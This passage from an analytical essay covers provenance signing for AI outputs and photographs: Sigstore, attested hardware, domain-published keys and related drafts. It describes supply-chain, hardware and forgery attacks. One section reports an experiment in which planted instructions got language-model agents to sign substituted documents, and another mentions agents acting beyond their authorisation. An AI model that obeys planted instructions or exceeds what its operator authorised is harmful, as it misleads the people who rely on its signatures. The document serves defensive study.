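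Figuera's protocol, Sello, comes closer to signing what agents do. Each service an agent calls signs a receipt for the call, encrypts it so only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log such as Rekor. An operator can't forge receipts without a service's key. But services keep long-lived keys in this version, although Figuera expects a move to certificates like Fulcio's. He reports that no services had adopted Sello.

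### Stolen logins

An attacker who can log in as the operator can get as many certificates from Fulcio as they want. On 11 May 2026, attackers did this to TanStack, a project that publishes JavaScript packages through npm.

SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for building software, explains how attackers published malicious TanStack packages. TanStack used GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, and one job ran code from outsiders with the project's permissions. The attackers' code planted malicious files in a shared cache, and the job that prepared releases later loaded them. The malicious code then read the login token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish packages. The signatures correctly named TanStack's repository and release job, so verifiers could not tell them from those on genuine releases.

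The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They could have done this within the life of a single certificate, and a monitor that checked the log hourly would probably have detected the attack only afterwards. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

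Unit 42, a security research group, reported that in June an attacker who had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account published at least 32 malicious packages with valid build records. In August, Red Hat nevertheless wrote in an article on agent cards that keyless signing leaves "nothing to leak".

An attacker may be able to publish a package without stealing a login. npm lets a package's owner choose a GitHub repository that may publish it, and npm identified that repository by name. If the owner later renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could often register the old name and publish the package with a valid build record. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages. It isn't known whether anyone exploited the flaw. GitHub, which owns npm, now ties each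 new publishing arrangement to the repository's permanent identity the first time the repository publishes successfully.

Sigstore's supporters can reply that a stolen login would be a problem under any system in which a login controls a key. Short certificates still limit how long the attacker can keep signing once the login is closed. Suppose an intruder spends three days on Acme's server before Acme notices and closes the login. With Sigstore, the intruder can sign for those three days and at most ten minutes more. With a 90-day certificate, an intruder who has copied the key can keep signing from elsewhere after the login is closed, perhaps for weeks.

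This works if the intruder is careless or Acme is quick, but the TanStack attackers needed only six minutes. To keep attackers away from the login, SLSA recommends build services that stop one job from tampering with another's cache and keep signing credentials out of reach of the code the job runs. It also recommends alerts for unusual events. Both TanStack jobs that published malware ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have exposed the attack within minutes. For an image generator, the equivalent would be to request certificates from a separate, locked-down program that checks each record before signing it.

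### The services that remain

Acme no longer keeps a long-lived key, but Fulcio, Rekor, the time-stamp authority and the identity provider all do. A thief with Fulcio's key could issue certificates in the name of any account, and a thief with the identity provider's key could log in as any of its users. These services are far more valuable targets than one operator's server.

Sigstore is designed so that such thefts leave evidence. Verifiers must reject any certificate that is not in the public log, so a thief can't use a false certificate without publishing it where the victim can find it. In the earlier example, by contrast, a thief who stole Issuer A's key could work in secret. Sigstore acknowledges that misconduct by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no outsiders monitor the logs. Fulcio does not check the log for its users, so an operator that never checks it gets much less protection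 than the design allows.

### Privacy and volume

Competitors and attackers can also read a public log. If Acme logged every picture separately, anyone could count its pictures and see when it was busy. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) acknowledges the general problem and points to research on privacy-preserving signing, such as the Speranza system. Encryption only partly helps. Sello hides the contents of receipts, but an observer can still see which service signed each one and group those that share an authorisation token. A company can run a private log instead, but then the public can't monitor it.

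Volume is a bigger obstacle for AI outputs than it was for software. An operator that produces a billion outputs a day makes about 11,600 a second. Figuera measured 467 bytes and about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time for each Sello receipt on a laptop. A billion outputs a day would therefore require 467 gigabytes of receipts and five or six processor cores running continuously, which a large company could easily afford.

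Waiting for the log may be harder to accept. Rekor v2 takes a few seconds to respond because it handles entries in batches. Sigstore targets 99.5% availability for its public log, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. An operator that released only logged outputs would have to stop during those hours or use a second log.

Operators could reduce the load by putting each second's outputs into a Merkle tree and signing only its root hash. That would mean 86,400 log entries a day instead of a billion, and each output would carry 14 extra hashes, or 448 bytes. The log would also no longer reveal how many outputs the operator made. But one false entry could cover thousands of false outputs.

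A server could instead use one key for the full ten minutes and log only the certificate, logging 144 certificates a day. A thief who copied the key during those ten minutes could then sign false outputs without adding anything to the log.

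## The case for and against signing keys in attested hardware

An operator can keep the key in a chip that makes copying very difficult, instead of limiting how long a copied key stays useful. Such chips generate the private key internally, sign hashes that other software sends them, and have no command for reading the key out. An intruder can then sign only while in control of the machine. In the earlier example of the three-day intrusion on Acme's server, the false signatures would stop once Acme shut the intruder out, even if the certificate were valid for another year.

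An issuer can't tell from a public key whether the matching private key is in such a chip or in an ordinary file. The chip's maker can provide evidence by certifying an attestation key for each device under the maker's own root. The device uses that key to sign a statement about the output key and the software around it, and the issuer certifies the output key only after checking this statement. A newspaper that later opens the signed output normally sees the issuer's certificate but not the attestation, so it relies on the issuer to have checked properly.

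Supporters of this approach, including Google, want a certificate to depend on evidence from the machine as well as promises from its owner. C2PA's staff review a product's design when its maker applies, but an issuer can demand fresh evidence from every copy of the product whenever that copy needs a certificate. The issuer also doesn't have to know who owns the device, which helps photographers who would be in danger if someone traced a picture to them.

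### How a Pixel 10 signs a photograph

Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every JPEG picture that their owners take with the Pixel Camera app. The Google Photos app also signs images that people edit with AI tools. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe Google's design, which works in outline like this:

1. The Titan M2, a security chip, generates a key pair. Apps reach the chip through an Android service called StrongBox.
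2. A function called Key Attestation produces a signed description of the key, the app that requested it and the state of the phone.
3. The phone sends the public key and this description to Google's certificate authority for C2PA.
4. The authority checks the description and issues a certificate.
5. When the owner takes a picture, Pixel Camera writes the record and the chip signs it.
6. A protected clock on the phone supplies the time-stamp, and the phone never uses that key for another picture.

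In step 4, the authority confirms that the key is in the security chip, that the request came from the real Pixel Camera app, and that the phone started up with a certified version of Android. It also sees how recently the phone received security patches. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* also requires that the chain of signatures lead to Google's attestation root and contain no keys on Google's revocation list. This evidence helped Pixel Camera reach C2PA's Assurance Level 2.

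The evidence about the phone's software comes from a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Each stage of start-up hashes the code of the next stage before running it, and derives a secret for that stage:

secret<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *F*(secret<sub>*i*</sub>, *H*(code<sub>*i*+1</sub>)),

where *F* is a one-way function. If someone alters the code of one stage, that stage and every later one get different secrets, and the phone can't produce the attestation that the original software would have produced. These hashes describe the software that the phone loaded. They do not register a change that an attacker makes later, while the phone is running.

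Google uses a new key for each image to protect privacy. If a phone signed all its pictures with one key, anyone could match a picture that its owner posted anonymously with another that she posted under her own name. Google's authority also keeps no log of information, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user. These protections also make revocation harder. If the design works as Lynch and Hanna describe, Google can revoke the certificate on one forged picture but can't find the other pictures that came from the same phone.

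The protected clock lets the phone time-stamp pictures without a connection. The phone sets the clock from a trusted source while online and keeps it running separately from Android's ordinary clock until someone switches the phone off. An intruder who controls Android but not the clock should therefore be unable to backdate a picture, but a false picture can still get a correct time stamp. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) says he is highly sceptical of the on-device clock but has not evaluated it.

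The record describes an ordinary Pixel 10 photograph only as a "computational capture", a term the IPTC added to its vocabulary in 2024 for pictures that a camera produces with some extra algorithmic processing.

Google controls most of this chain. It designs the phone's main processor, operating system and camera app, runs the certificate authority, holds the attestation root and sits on C2PA's steering committee. It can therefore repair a fault at almost any layer without waiting for others, but outsiders depend heavily on its judgement about its own products. Lynch and Hanna also acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest patches.

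### How an enclave can sign an AI model's outputs

Server processors offer a different kind of protection, called an enclave. This is an area of memory that the processor encrypts and closes off from other software, including the server's operating system. When a program starts in an enclave, the processor computes a measurement, *M*, which is a hash of the program and its initial data.

Suppose Acme runs its image generator this way. The program generates a key pair (*sk*, *pk*) inside the enclave, and *sk* never leaves. The issuer sends a random number, *n*. The processor then signs a statement, called a quote, with its attestation key *ak*:

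*Q* = Sign(*ak*, *M* ‖ *H*(*pk* ‖ *n*) ‖ *v*),

where *v* is the version of the processor's firmware and ‖ means joining data end to end. The issuer traces *ak* to the chip maker's root and compares *M* with the measurement of the program it has approved. It recomputes *H*(*pk* ‖ *n*) to confirm that the quote belongs to this key and isn't a copy of an old one, and checks whether version *v* has known flaws. It then certifies *pk*.

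If Acme changes one line of the program, *M* changes and the issuer refuses the next certificate. But the issuer can't tell from *M* what the program does unless Acme publishes the source code with a build process that reproduces *M*, or an auditor the issuer trusts has examined the program.

Acme also has to account for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A server usually loads these after the program starts, so *M* doesn't include them. Acme can write the expected hash of the weights into the program and make it reject weights that don't match. Large models mostly run on graphics processors, which need their own attestations. The issuer must then confirm that the graphics processor in the attestation is the one the enclave is using.

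### Stolen keys, misused keys and false attestations

A false signature looks the same to the newspaper whether a thief copied the key, an intruder misused it without copying it, or the issuer certified it on false evidence, but the remedies differ.

| What went wrong | Where the output key is | What ends the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Key theft | A thief has a copy | Revoke its certificate and generate a new key |
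| Misuse of a sound key | Still in its chip or enclave | Repair or restrict the software that submits data for signing, and revoke the certificates on records that may be false |
| False attestation | Possibly on an ordinary computer | Revoke the attestation key, revoke the certificates that issuers granted on its evidence, and fix or exclude the hardware |

Replacing the output key helps only if the key was stolen. A camera with faulty firmware will still sign false pictures with a new key, and someone who can forge attestations can get new keys certified.

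### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware version 2.00 for the Z6III camera, along with the Nikon Authenticity Service, which put C2PA signatures on photographs. Nikon offered the service mainly to media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness.

Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. He owned two Z6IIIs and had set up signing on only one. That camera's Multiple Exposure mode could merge a new exposure with an older image, including one from the other camera. He used it to merge a black exposure with an image of the words "Hacked by Horshack!", which he had made in Photoshop. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's online tool accepted the picture, although Horshack had not broken the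 camera's cryptography.

He later got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, which went further than photographing the picture on a screen.

PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could make the mode reject unsigned images, and Horshack suggested that the camera could stop signing multiple exposures. Nikon might also keep the feature and note in the record that one part of the picture came from an unknown source. These are all firmware changes, and storing the key more securely would not have helped.

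Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports. Later that month it emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon told users, including honest photographers, that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance.

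Forgeries still passed validation after the revocation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* describes two gaps. A camera deleted its certificate when it next connected to Nikon's cloud service, so a camera that never connected could keep signing. The available validation tools, including online ones, did not check for revocation by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. The pictures failed when he forced a tool to check. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source verifier, to make the check automatic. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

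The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after its suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 in October. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covered lenses, burst photography and menu names, but included neither a repair to the signing function nor a date for its return.

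Nikon has also been working with the news agency AFP on a watermark that would survive the loss of a file's metadata, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. The watermark would help when a website strips out the signed record, but it would not by itself fix the Z6III's fault, because a camera that signs a merged picture could also watermark one.

### False photographs from Android phones

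Nikon's trouble came from a feature in its own firmware that was available to every owner. Even when the camera app has no such fault, an attacker who takes over the operating system can get false pictures signed. Buchanan (2026) showed this on Android in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*. On 25 August 2026, he published an AI-generated image that a C2PA verifier identified as an unedited photograph from Pixel Camera. YouTube also wrongly labelled one of his videos "Captured with a camera".

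Buchanan gained root access, which is full control of the phone's operating system, and used it to send data to the security chip as if it came from the camera app. The chip signed the data. The private keys never left the chip, but its signatures became worthless as evidence that the pictures were photographs.

Key Attestation detects the usual way of getting root access, in which the owner unlocks the phone's bootloader, the program that starts Android. The attestation shows that the bootloader is unlocked, and Google refuses to certify keys for the phone. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running system leaves the bootloader locked and the start-up software unchanged. The attestation is still accurate, so Google's servers keep certifying keys. Using a fresh key for each picture does not help, because the compromised phone can keep requesting more.

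Google's defence is to patch flaws quickly and let issuers require recent patches. Buchanan doubts that this is enough. When he wrote, the public could download exploits that worked on fully updated Pixels. Governments and phone-forensics companies also keep private exploits that no patch addresses. Attackers can tamper with a phone's hardware cheaply too, and he considers most such attacks impossible to patch on existing devices.

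He goes a little far in concluding that C2PA on Android is broken beyond realistic repair. His first hardware method still worked on Pixels, but it stopped working on a cheap Samsung phone after a security update, so software can block at least some of these attacks. He also reports testing the software exploit himself only on the Pixel 8a and 9a, not on the Pixel 10. Still, the checks that Lynch and Hanna list for the Pixel 10 cover its start-up, patches, app and key, and none would obviously reveal a later takeover. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, reports that contestants at a hacking contest in October earned $560,000 for exploits against Pixel 10 phones. An issuer therefore can't safely assume that the phone's software is always intact, although these exploits don't show that anyone has forged a Pixel 10 photograph.

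Buchanan says he reported his findings to the relevant parties at least 90 days before publication. After he published, the camera label disappeared from his YouTube video, apparently because Google removed it by hand, and he linked to another video instead. Removing the label did not stop the method from working. Google had already said in 2025 that it was working with C2PA on higher assurance levels that would push protections deeper into hardware. These would help if the camera's sensor sent its data to the signing chip by a route that Android could not touch, because root access would then no longer be enough to sign an arbitrary file. Stronger protection for the key alone would not prevent this kind of forgery.

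More people now see these labels. On 2 September, Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that Google's messaging app could display the credentials of supported photos, videos and audio. If a photo comes from a compromised phone, the history in those credentials may be false.

### Attestation keys from server processors

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks on enclaves. In both, they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted an Intel processor's attestation key. WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail on those with the newer DDR5.

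Someone who has *ak* can produce a valid quote with any contents. A dishonest Acme could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, put the new *pk* in a quote with the approved program's *M*, and sign the quote with *ak*. The issuer would find a genuine chain to Intel's root, the right measurement, the right random number and current firmware, and would certify a key that had never been in an enclave. Acme could then sign anything with that key.

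TEE.fail also reports extracting a signing key from a program running under AMD's version of this protection. This is the kind of key theft Acme would most want to prevent if it kept its output key on such a server. The paper then describes using forged Intel attestations to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI workloads, so that a model could appear to run in a protected environment when it did not.

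Both attacks exploited a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted form, so an observer could work out secrets. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Stronger encryption would require hardware changes, take up memory and reduce speed.

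How much this matters depends on whom the enclave is supposed to protect against. If Acme wants to keep remote intruders away from its key, and a careful cloud company guards the building, the chip makers' answer is reasonable. But Acme can also use an enclave to convince customers that it is running the model it claims to run. In that case the enclave has to protect against Acme, which might cheat, and Acme or the company hosting its server can open the machine.

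An issuer can choose to accept attestations only from processors that a cloud company has registered as being in its own guarded buildings. This makes the attack harder, but the issuer then has to trust the cloud company's word, and attestation was supposed to reduce the need for that trust. Revocation works only when someone knows which key has been copied, and a quote made with a copied key contains nothing to distinguish it from a real one.

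Android has had a similar problem with leaked keyboxes, the sets of attestation keys that manufacturers install on phones. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that these can produce attestations that look valid until the keys are revoked. The Pixel 10 uses a newer system, Remote Key Provisioning, in which devices get fresh attestation certificates online, so a leaked set is useful for less time. This doesn't stop someone from passing off a genuine attestation from a clean device as one from another phone, as Le Guevel (2026) did.

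### What an AI service's key will sign

Many AI services would resemble the compromised phone. If Acme puts its key in a secure chip but lets the server's software submit any image for signing, whoever controls that software can get any image signed. If an AI agent decides what to sign, an intruder may not need to control the software, because the agent may follow instructions hidden in a document.

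In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) gave three language models access to a signing key in a hardware keystore, which was emulated in software for most of the work, and planted instructions in material that the models read. Instructions to sign a different document succeeded in 16 of 72 trials, and instructions to sign an extra document before the real task succeeded in 2 of 36. In total, the attacks worked in 18 of 108 trials, about 17%, although no key left the keystore. The experimenters had told the models to follow all instructions, which probably raised the rate. A fourth model resisted almost all the attacks.

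The main remedy is a hash check. Before the agent reads anything, the operator registers the hash *h* = *H*(*m*) of the document *m* it wants signed. When the agent submits a document *m*′, the software in front of the keystore compares *H*(*m*′) with *h* and rejects the request if they differ. With this check and the other defences running, none of the 108 attacks succeeded.

The operator can register a hash only for a document that already exists, so for tasks such as "process my inbox and sign what needs signing", Sambrook and Sovio require a person to approve each signature. Planted instructions in the descriptions of the agent's tools succeeded in 87% of trials with one model and every trial with another when approval wasn't required, and in none when it was. The experiment counted every request referred to a person as blocked, so it doesn't measure how often tired reviewers would approve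 a bad one.

They also tried another language model as a judge. It caught substitutions when the operator had named a document and the false one had an unrelated name. But it approved the false document in all 60 trials where that document had a plausible name, such as one suggesting it was a final approved version of the contract.

Neither remedy suits an image generator. Acme can't register the hash of a picture that the model hasn't made yet. Reviewing a million pictures a day at five seconds each would take about 174 people working eight-hour shifts, and they couldn't tell by looking whether a picture came from Acme's model or from an intruder. Sambrook and Sovio's checks also run in software outside the keystore and assume that nobody has taken over the operating system, but Buchanan took it over.

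Acme can run the computation that generates an image in the same enclave as the signing key. A camera maker has no equivalent, because a photograph begins with light from outside the device, and no chip can confirm that the light came from a real scene rather than a screen. If the measured program in Acme's enclave signs only images that the model inside it has just produced, and has no function for accepting a finished image, an intruder elsewhere on the server cannot submit a forgery for signing. The intruder would have to find a flaw in the program or attack the processor itself.

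The arrangement is weaker once Acme lets customers upload pictures for editing. A customer could upload a news photograph, ask for a change too small to notice, and receive almost the same photograph with a signed record that an AI model had generated it. The customer could then use the record to dismiss a real event as fake. To prevent this, the program has to record that it edited an uploaded picture of unknown origin, and include a hash of the upload so that others can compare the upload with the result.

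## The case for keys that each operator publishes for itself

C2PA's trust list, Sigstore and attested hardware all need an outside authority to certify Acme's key. Acme could instead publish the key on its own website, say at acme.example, and let customers' software fetch it from there. Those customers already rely on that domain name to reach Acme, so taking the key from the same place requires little new trust. Acme doesn't have to pay a fee, sign a legal agreement or wait for a review, and nobody can refuse it a certificate.

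The arrangement also suits text. A C2PA record usually travels inside a media file, but a language model's answer often reaches a customer's program as a short message through an API, an interface between programs. The signature can travel in the same message. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that a provider add one field to each response, with a signature that covers hashes of the request and the answer. The customer's software fetches the provider's keys from a fixed address on the provider's domain. The rest of the response stays the same, so older software keeps working.

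Many customers reach a model through a middleman, so they have a reason to want providers to publish their own keys. Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, which had been used in 187 papers. Almost 46% of the service addresses the auditors tested failed a check of the model's identity. A middleman can't sign as the provider without the provider's key.

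Large companies already publish keys this way for a related purpose. OpenAI signs the requests its cloud browser sends to websites and publishes the keys on chatgpt.com, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The software developer Simon Willison came across such a signature in August 2025, set to expire after an hour. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has adopted, describes the protocol. Websites can use these signatures to identify who is visiting, but the signatures don't cover the answers that ChatGPT gives its users.

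### Flores: a seal on each response

Email once had the same weakness, since anyone could send mail under any address. Three standards now reduce it. With DKIM, the sender's server signs each message, and the receiver finds the public key in the sender's domain records. With SPF, a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. With DMARC, the domain states what receivers should do with messages that fail the other checks. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) adapts all three to AI.

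The seal is the counterpart of DKIM. It is a signature over the exact bytes of the answer, together with the model's name, the provider's name, the time and a hash of the request. It also covers a random number that the customer's software sent with the request, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. If Acme streams an answer word by word, it sends one seal before the text and another after it. The first covers everything except the text, so the customer's software can reject a wrong provider or an unlisted model before displaying any text.

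Instead of SPF's list, a body called a registrar publishes and signs a register of each provider's keys, models and service addresses. Verifiers must already have the registrar's public key.

Acme then adds a record to its own domain that names Acme's entry in the register, gives a hash of Acme's set of keys, and states whether Acme seals every response. If Acme promises to seal every response, a missing seal counts as a failure, so a middleman gains nothing by stripping the seal. The hash protects Acme if a thief steals the registrar's key. The thief could write a false entry for Acme, but the keys in it would not match the hash on Acme's domain. The thief could still mark Acme's real entry as revoked, or forge entries for providers that publish no hash.

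Suppose a middleman charges for Acme's best model but secretly uses its cheapest. The middleman can't forge Acme's seal. If it removes the seal, the answer fails verification, and if it passes the seal on, the customer sees the cheap model's name. Acme itself could still sign a false model name, but Flores argues that the customer would then hold signed evidence of the lie.

The effect of withdrawing a key depends on the reason. If the register marks a key as retired, seals dated before its retirement remain valid. If the register marks it as compromised, every seal made with it becomes invalid, because a thief could put any date on a new seal.

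Adding a key is harder than it should be. It changes the hash, so Acme's domain record and the register must change together. Verifiers keep copies of both, and under the recommended setting a copy of the register may be up to an hour old. Until both copies are updated, some verifiers will compare a new hash with an old register, or the reverse, and the rules require them to treat genuine answers as coming from an unknown source.

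Email also gives some idea of how well organisations maintain such records. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) examined 915 organisations that Chile classes as critical operators and found faults in the email settings of 766, or 84%. Common faults included broken DKIM records and DMARC policies set only to monitor, which do nothing to stop forged mail. AI providers are fewer and probably more skilled, but a provider that declines to promise a seal on every response leaves customers exposed to forgeries, much as a monitoring-only policy leaves people who receive email.

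### Sharif: signatures from training data to output

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, wants a customer or regulator to be able to trace an answer back to the data that shaped the model. The provider signs a series of statements, each containing a hash of the one before:

1. **Training data.** The provider hashes every document and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, so it can later prove that a given document was in the collection without revealing the others.
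2. **Weights.** It signs a hash of the model's weights, layer by layer if the model is large.
3. **Compression.** If it shrinks the model to run more cheaply, it records how far each layer differs from the original. An unusually large difference may mean that someone has tampered with the layer.
4. **Deployment.** It names the key that one running copy of the model will use, and can include an attestation from the hardware.
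5. **Output.** That key signs a hash of each answer, with the model's name, the hash of the weights, the time and optionally a hash of the request.

Three tiers of keys sign these statements. The provider's root key certifies a key for each family of models, and that family key signs the statements about weights and deployment. Each deployment has its own key for signing outputs.

In the everyday check, the customer's software downloads the current keys from the provider's website and uses the right one to verify the answer's signature. It never uses the root key, so anyone who can change the key file on Acme's web server can add a key that passes this check. The longer check, meant for audits, also verifies the signed deployment statement that names the output key.

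| | Flores | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The registrar's key, with the provider's domain record as a second check | The provider's own root key; in the everyday check, its domain |
| Who can change the root | Whoever configures the verifier | The provider |
| Life of keys | No fixed limit; the register itself expires, after an hour under the recommended setting | Years for the root, months for model keys, days to weeks for output keys |
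| Withdrawal | The registrar marks the key as retired or compromised, or revokes the provider's entry | The provider deletes a compromised output key from its website and publishes a signed notice |

Neither design shows which model produced an answer. Acme computes the hash of the weights itself, so it could sign the hash of its best model while running its cheapest. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes stronger evidence. The provider would have to prove that it holds a record of a computation that matches, within set tolerances, the published weights, the hidden instructions and the method of choosing words. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary processor. Acme would still need a signature to show that the answer came from Acme.

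Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the IETF and that lapse within six months unless someone renews or replaces them. The IETF has endorsed neither. Flores's draft is dated 7 August 2026 and will lapse on 8 February 2027. Sharif's is dated 31 March and lapsed on 2 October. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) is a third individual draft for signed receipts on AI outputs.

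Flores has published working verification software, a mock provider and two demonstration domains. But no production register exists, and he knew of no AI provider that signed its responses, so there is no evidence yet of how either system would handle real customers, mistakes or theft.

### AIREP: evidence for each decision

An agent that can block a payment or stop a process might do something its operator didn't authorise. Abak's AIREP, first published in August 2026, uses separate signed records for a decision, the instruction that follows, its execution and its effect. The instruction record contains a hash of the authorised action, and the execution record contains a hash of the action the software reports taking. If Acme's agent had permission to pay one account but paid another, the two hashes would differ, provided both records were accurate.

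Abak defines three levels of assurance for a record:

- **Core** means that the record has the right structure and its hashes agree. An attacker could invent a whole series of records that met this standard.
- **Authenticated** means that the signature also passes with a key that the verifier already accepts as the operator's and has not revoked.
- **Witnessed** means that an independent party has also signed a recent statement of how many records the series contains and the hash of the last one.

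The third level deals with deletions. Suppose Acme's agent makes 100 records and Acme deletes the last 20 before an investigation. The other 80 still have valid signatures and link to one another, but if a witness has stated that the series reached 100, the verifier can tell that records are missing. The verifier decides whom to accept as a witness. A second key is not enough to make a witness independent, because Acme could hold both keys.

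AIREP's root is the verifier's own set of accepted keys. Abak acknowledges that issuing keys, delegating authority and governing that set remain outside the protocol. An operator could fill the gap with keys on its domain, a register or a conventional certificate authority. Once a verifier revokes an operator's key, even that operator's old records fall to Core, and a date the operator wrote itself can't restore them.

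The protocol is still experimental. One outside developer wrote software that produces records for an early version, and another wrote a verifier for a later version. The verifier gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases, and the project attributes the other case to a mistake in the expected answer. Nobody has yet shown that records from one outside developer's software pass another outside developer's verifier under the same version of the protocol.

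### What a stolen domain gives a thief

If people trust Acme's keys because they are published on its domain, anyone who takes over the domain can replace them. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because a thief who controls the domain can get a valid web certificate for it. *did:self A registry-less DID method* (2025) points out that did:web, a system for publishing keys on ordinary websites, still depends on HTTPS to deliver them safely. Acme therefore still relies on the certificate authorities that issue web certificates, although it never asked one to certify its signing key.

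van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026), in *Domijn*, tested ten companies that sell Dutch domain names. All ten offered a second login step with a six-digit code, but only two required it. Two limited the number of wrong codes for each account. Three others blocked only the guesser's internet address, which the researchers got round by changing address, and five had no effective limit. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker who already had the password would have a better than even chance of finding a valid code within an hour. The researchers estimate that between 2% and 8% of the domains they studied had a working password in some leaked collection. They failed to talk any helpdesk into giving them access, and they rate a takeover as fairly unlikely but very damaging.

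A big provider can buy better protection. The researchers found that major Dutch institutions mostly keep their main domains with specialist or members-only companies, or with the market leader. The Dutch registry also offers to telephone a named person before it makes a change, although none of the ten companies supported this service.

With a plain key file, someone who steals Acme's domain can add a key and sign as Acme. Flores's register blocks this, because the thief's key isn't in Acme's signed entry. But verifiers use Acme's domain record to find that entry, so a thief with their own entry in the same register could point the record there instead. The thief's seals would then pass the draft's checks, but under the thief's name, so customers would notice only if their software compared that name with the one they expected.

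A stronger defence is to accept a new key only if it is approved with the old one. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, the current controller must authorise a new key. KERI, a system that *did:self* discusses, uses a signed transfer from each key to the next, and witnesses store copies of the transfers. A thief who had Acme's domain but not its old key could not replace the key. Neither could Acme if it lost the old key, and a thief who stole that key could approve a successor. *OpenAgenet* allows a separate recovery key, which Acme could keep offline, as certificate authorities do with their root keys.

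Domains also change hands without any theft. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) measured how often other systems keep relying on a domain's former owner. Maven Central, a library of Java software, checks ownership once, and for 15% of its domain-based names, the ownership it had checked no longer held. For domain names linked to cryptocurrency wallets by a similar one-time check, the figure was 24%. A newer method avoids the problem by checking the domain at every use.

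A register of AI operators should recheck the domains it lists. But if Acme closes and a stranger buys acme.example, a register that rechecks the domain will retrieve whatever the stranger publishes there about Acme's old keys.

### Who belongs in the register

The newspaper can't tell from a valid key at acme-images.example whether Acme owns that domain. Guan warns that a verifier must never trust a signer just because it publishes a valid key file. The verifier needs its own list of accepted signers, or a rule that the key must come from the same domain as the service the verifier called.

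The second option works well for Acme's direct customers, who chose acme.example themselves, and it needs no register. But the newspaper got its picture from someone other than Acme, so it needs somebody to tell it which domain is Acme's.

A registrar that chooses or checks providers becomes a gatekeeper, and Flores doesn't explain how it would do either. Private companies have begun to fill this role for automated web traffic. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, for example, marks OpenAI's agent as verified and gives the address of its keys. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a standard file in which an operator would publish its identity, purpose and keys. This would make such directories easier to compile.

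Supporters can reply that a register entry costs less than a certificate and that a customer can choose another register. Both points are fair, but a register has to judge every operator, whereas C2PA's list covers only the authorities that certify operators. If most software used one register by default, exclusion from it would hurt an operator about as much as exclusion from C2PA's list.

### Missing keys and conflicting keys

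Sharif recommends that a provider remove a replaced output key from its website after 30 days and keep it in an archive. A customer who disputes an answer six weeks later must ask the provider, the other party to the dispute, for the key. Unless the customer finds the revocation notice, they can't tell from the missing key whether the provider retired it normally or withdrew it after a theft.

Flores's register can keep retired keys available. But a provider could disown embarrassing answers by falsely reporting a key as compromised, and outsiders couldn't tell that the report was false. He advises customers to save their original verdict together with the signed register they used to reach it.

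A provider could also show different keys to different people. Acme might use its web server to give one customer a special key, sign that customer's answers with it, and later deny that the key was Acme's. *Fortress* (2026) calls this a split-view attack and explains why users struggle to detect it when all their messages to one another pass through the server they suspect. Acme's customers can compare keys by other routes, but few would. A public log of every version of the register would make the comparison routine, but Flores leaves that to future work. AIREP's witnesses don't solve the problem by themselves, because a dishonest witness can sign two conflicting statements.

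A signed register at least leaves evidence. If a registrar signs two versions of the register for the same moment, each listing a different key for Acme, anyone who obtains both can prove it. A customer who downloaded an unsigned key file from Acme's website can't prove that Acme published it, because the customer could have written the file.

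## Can a signed output be trusted after its certificate expires?

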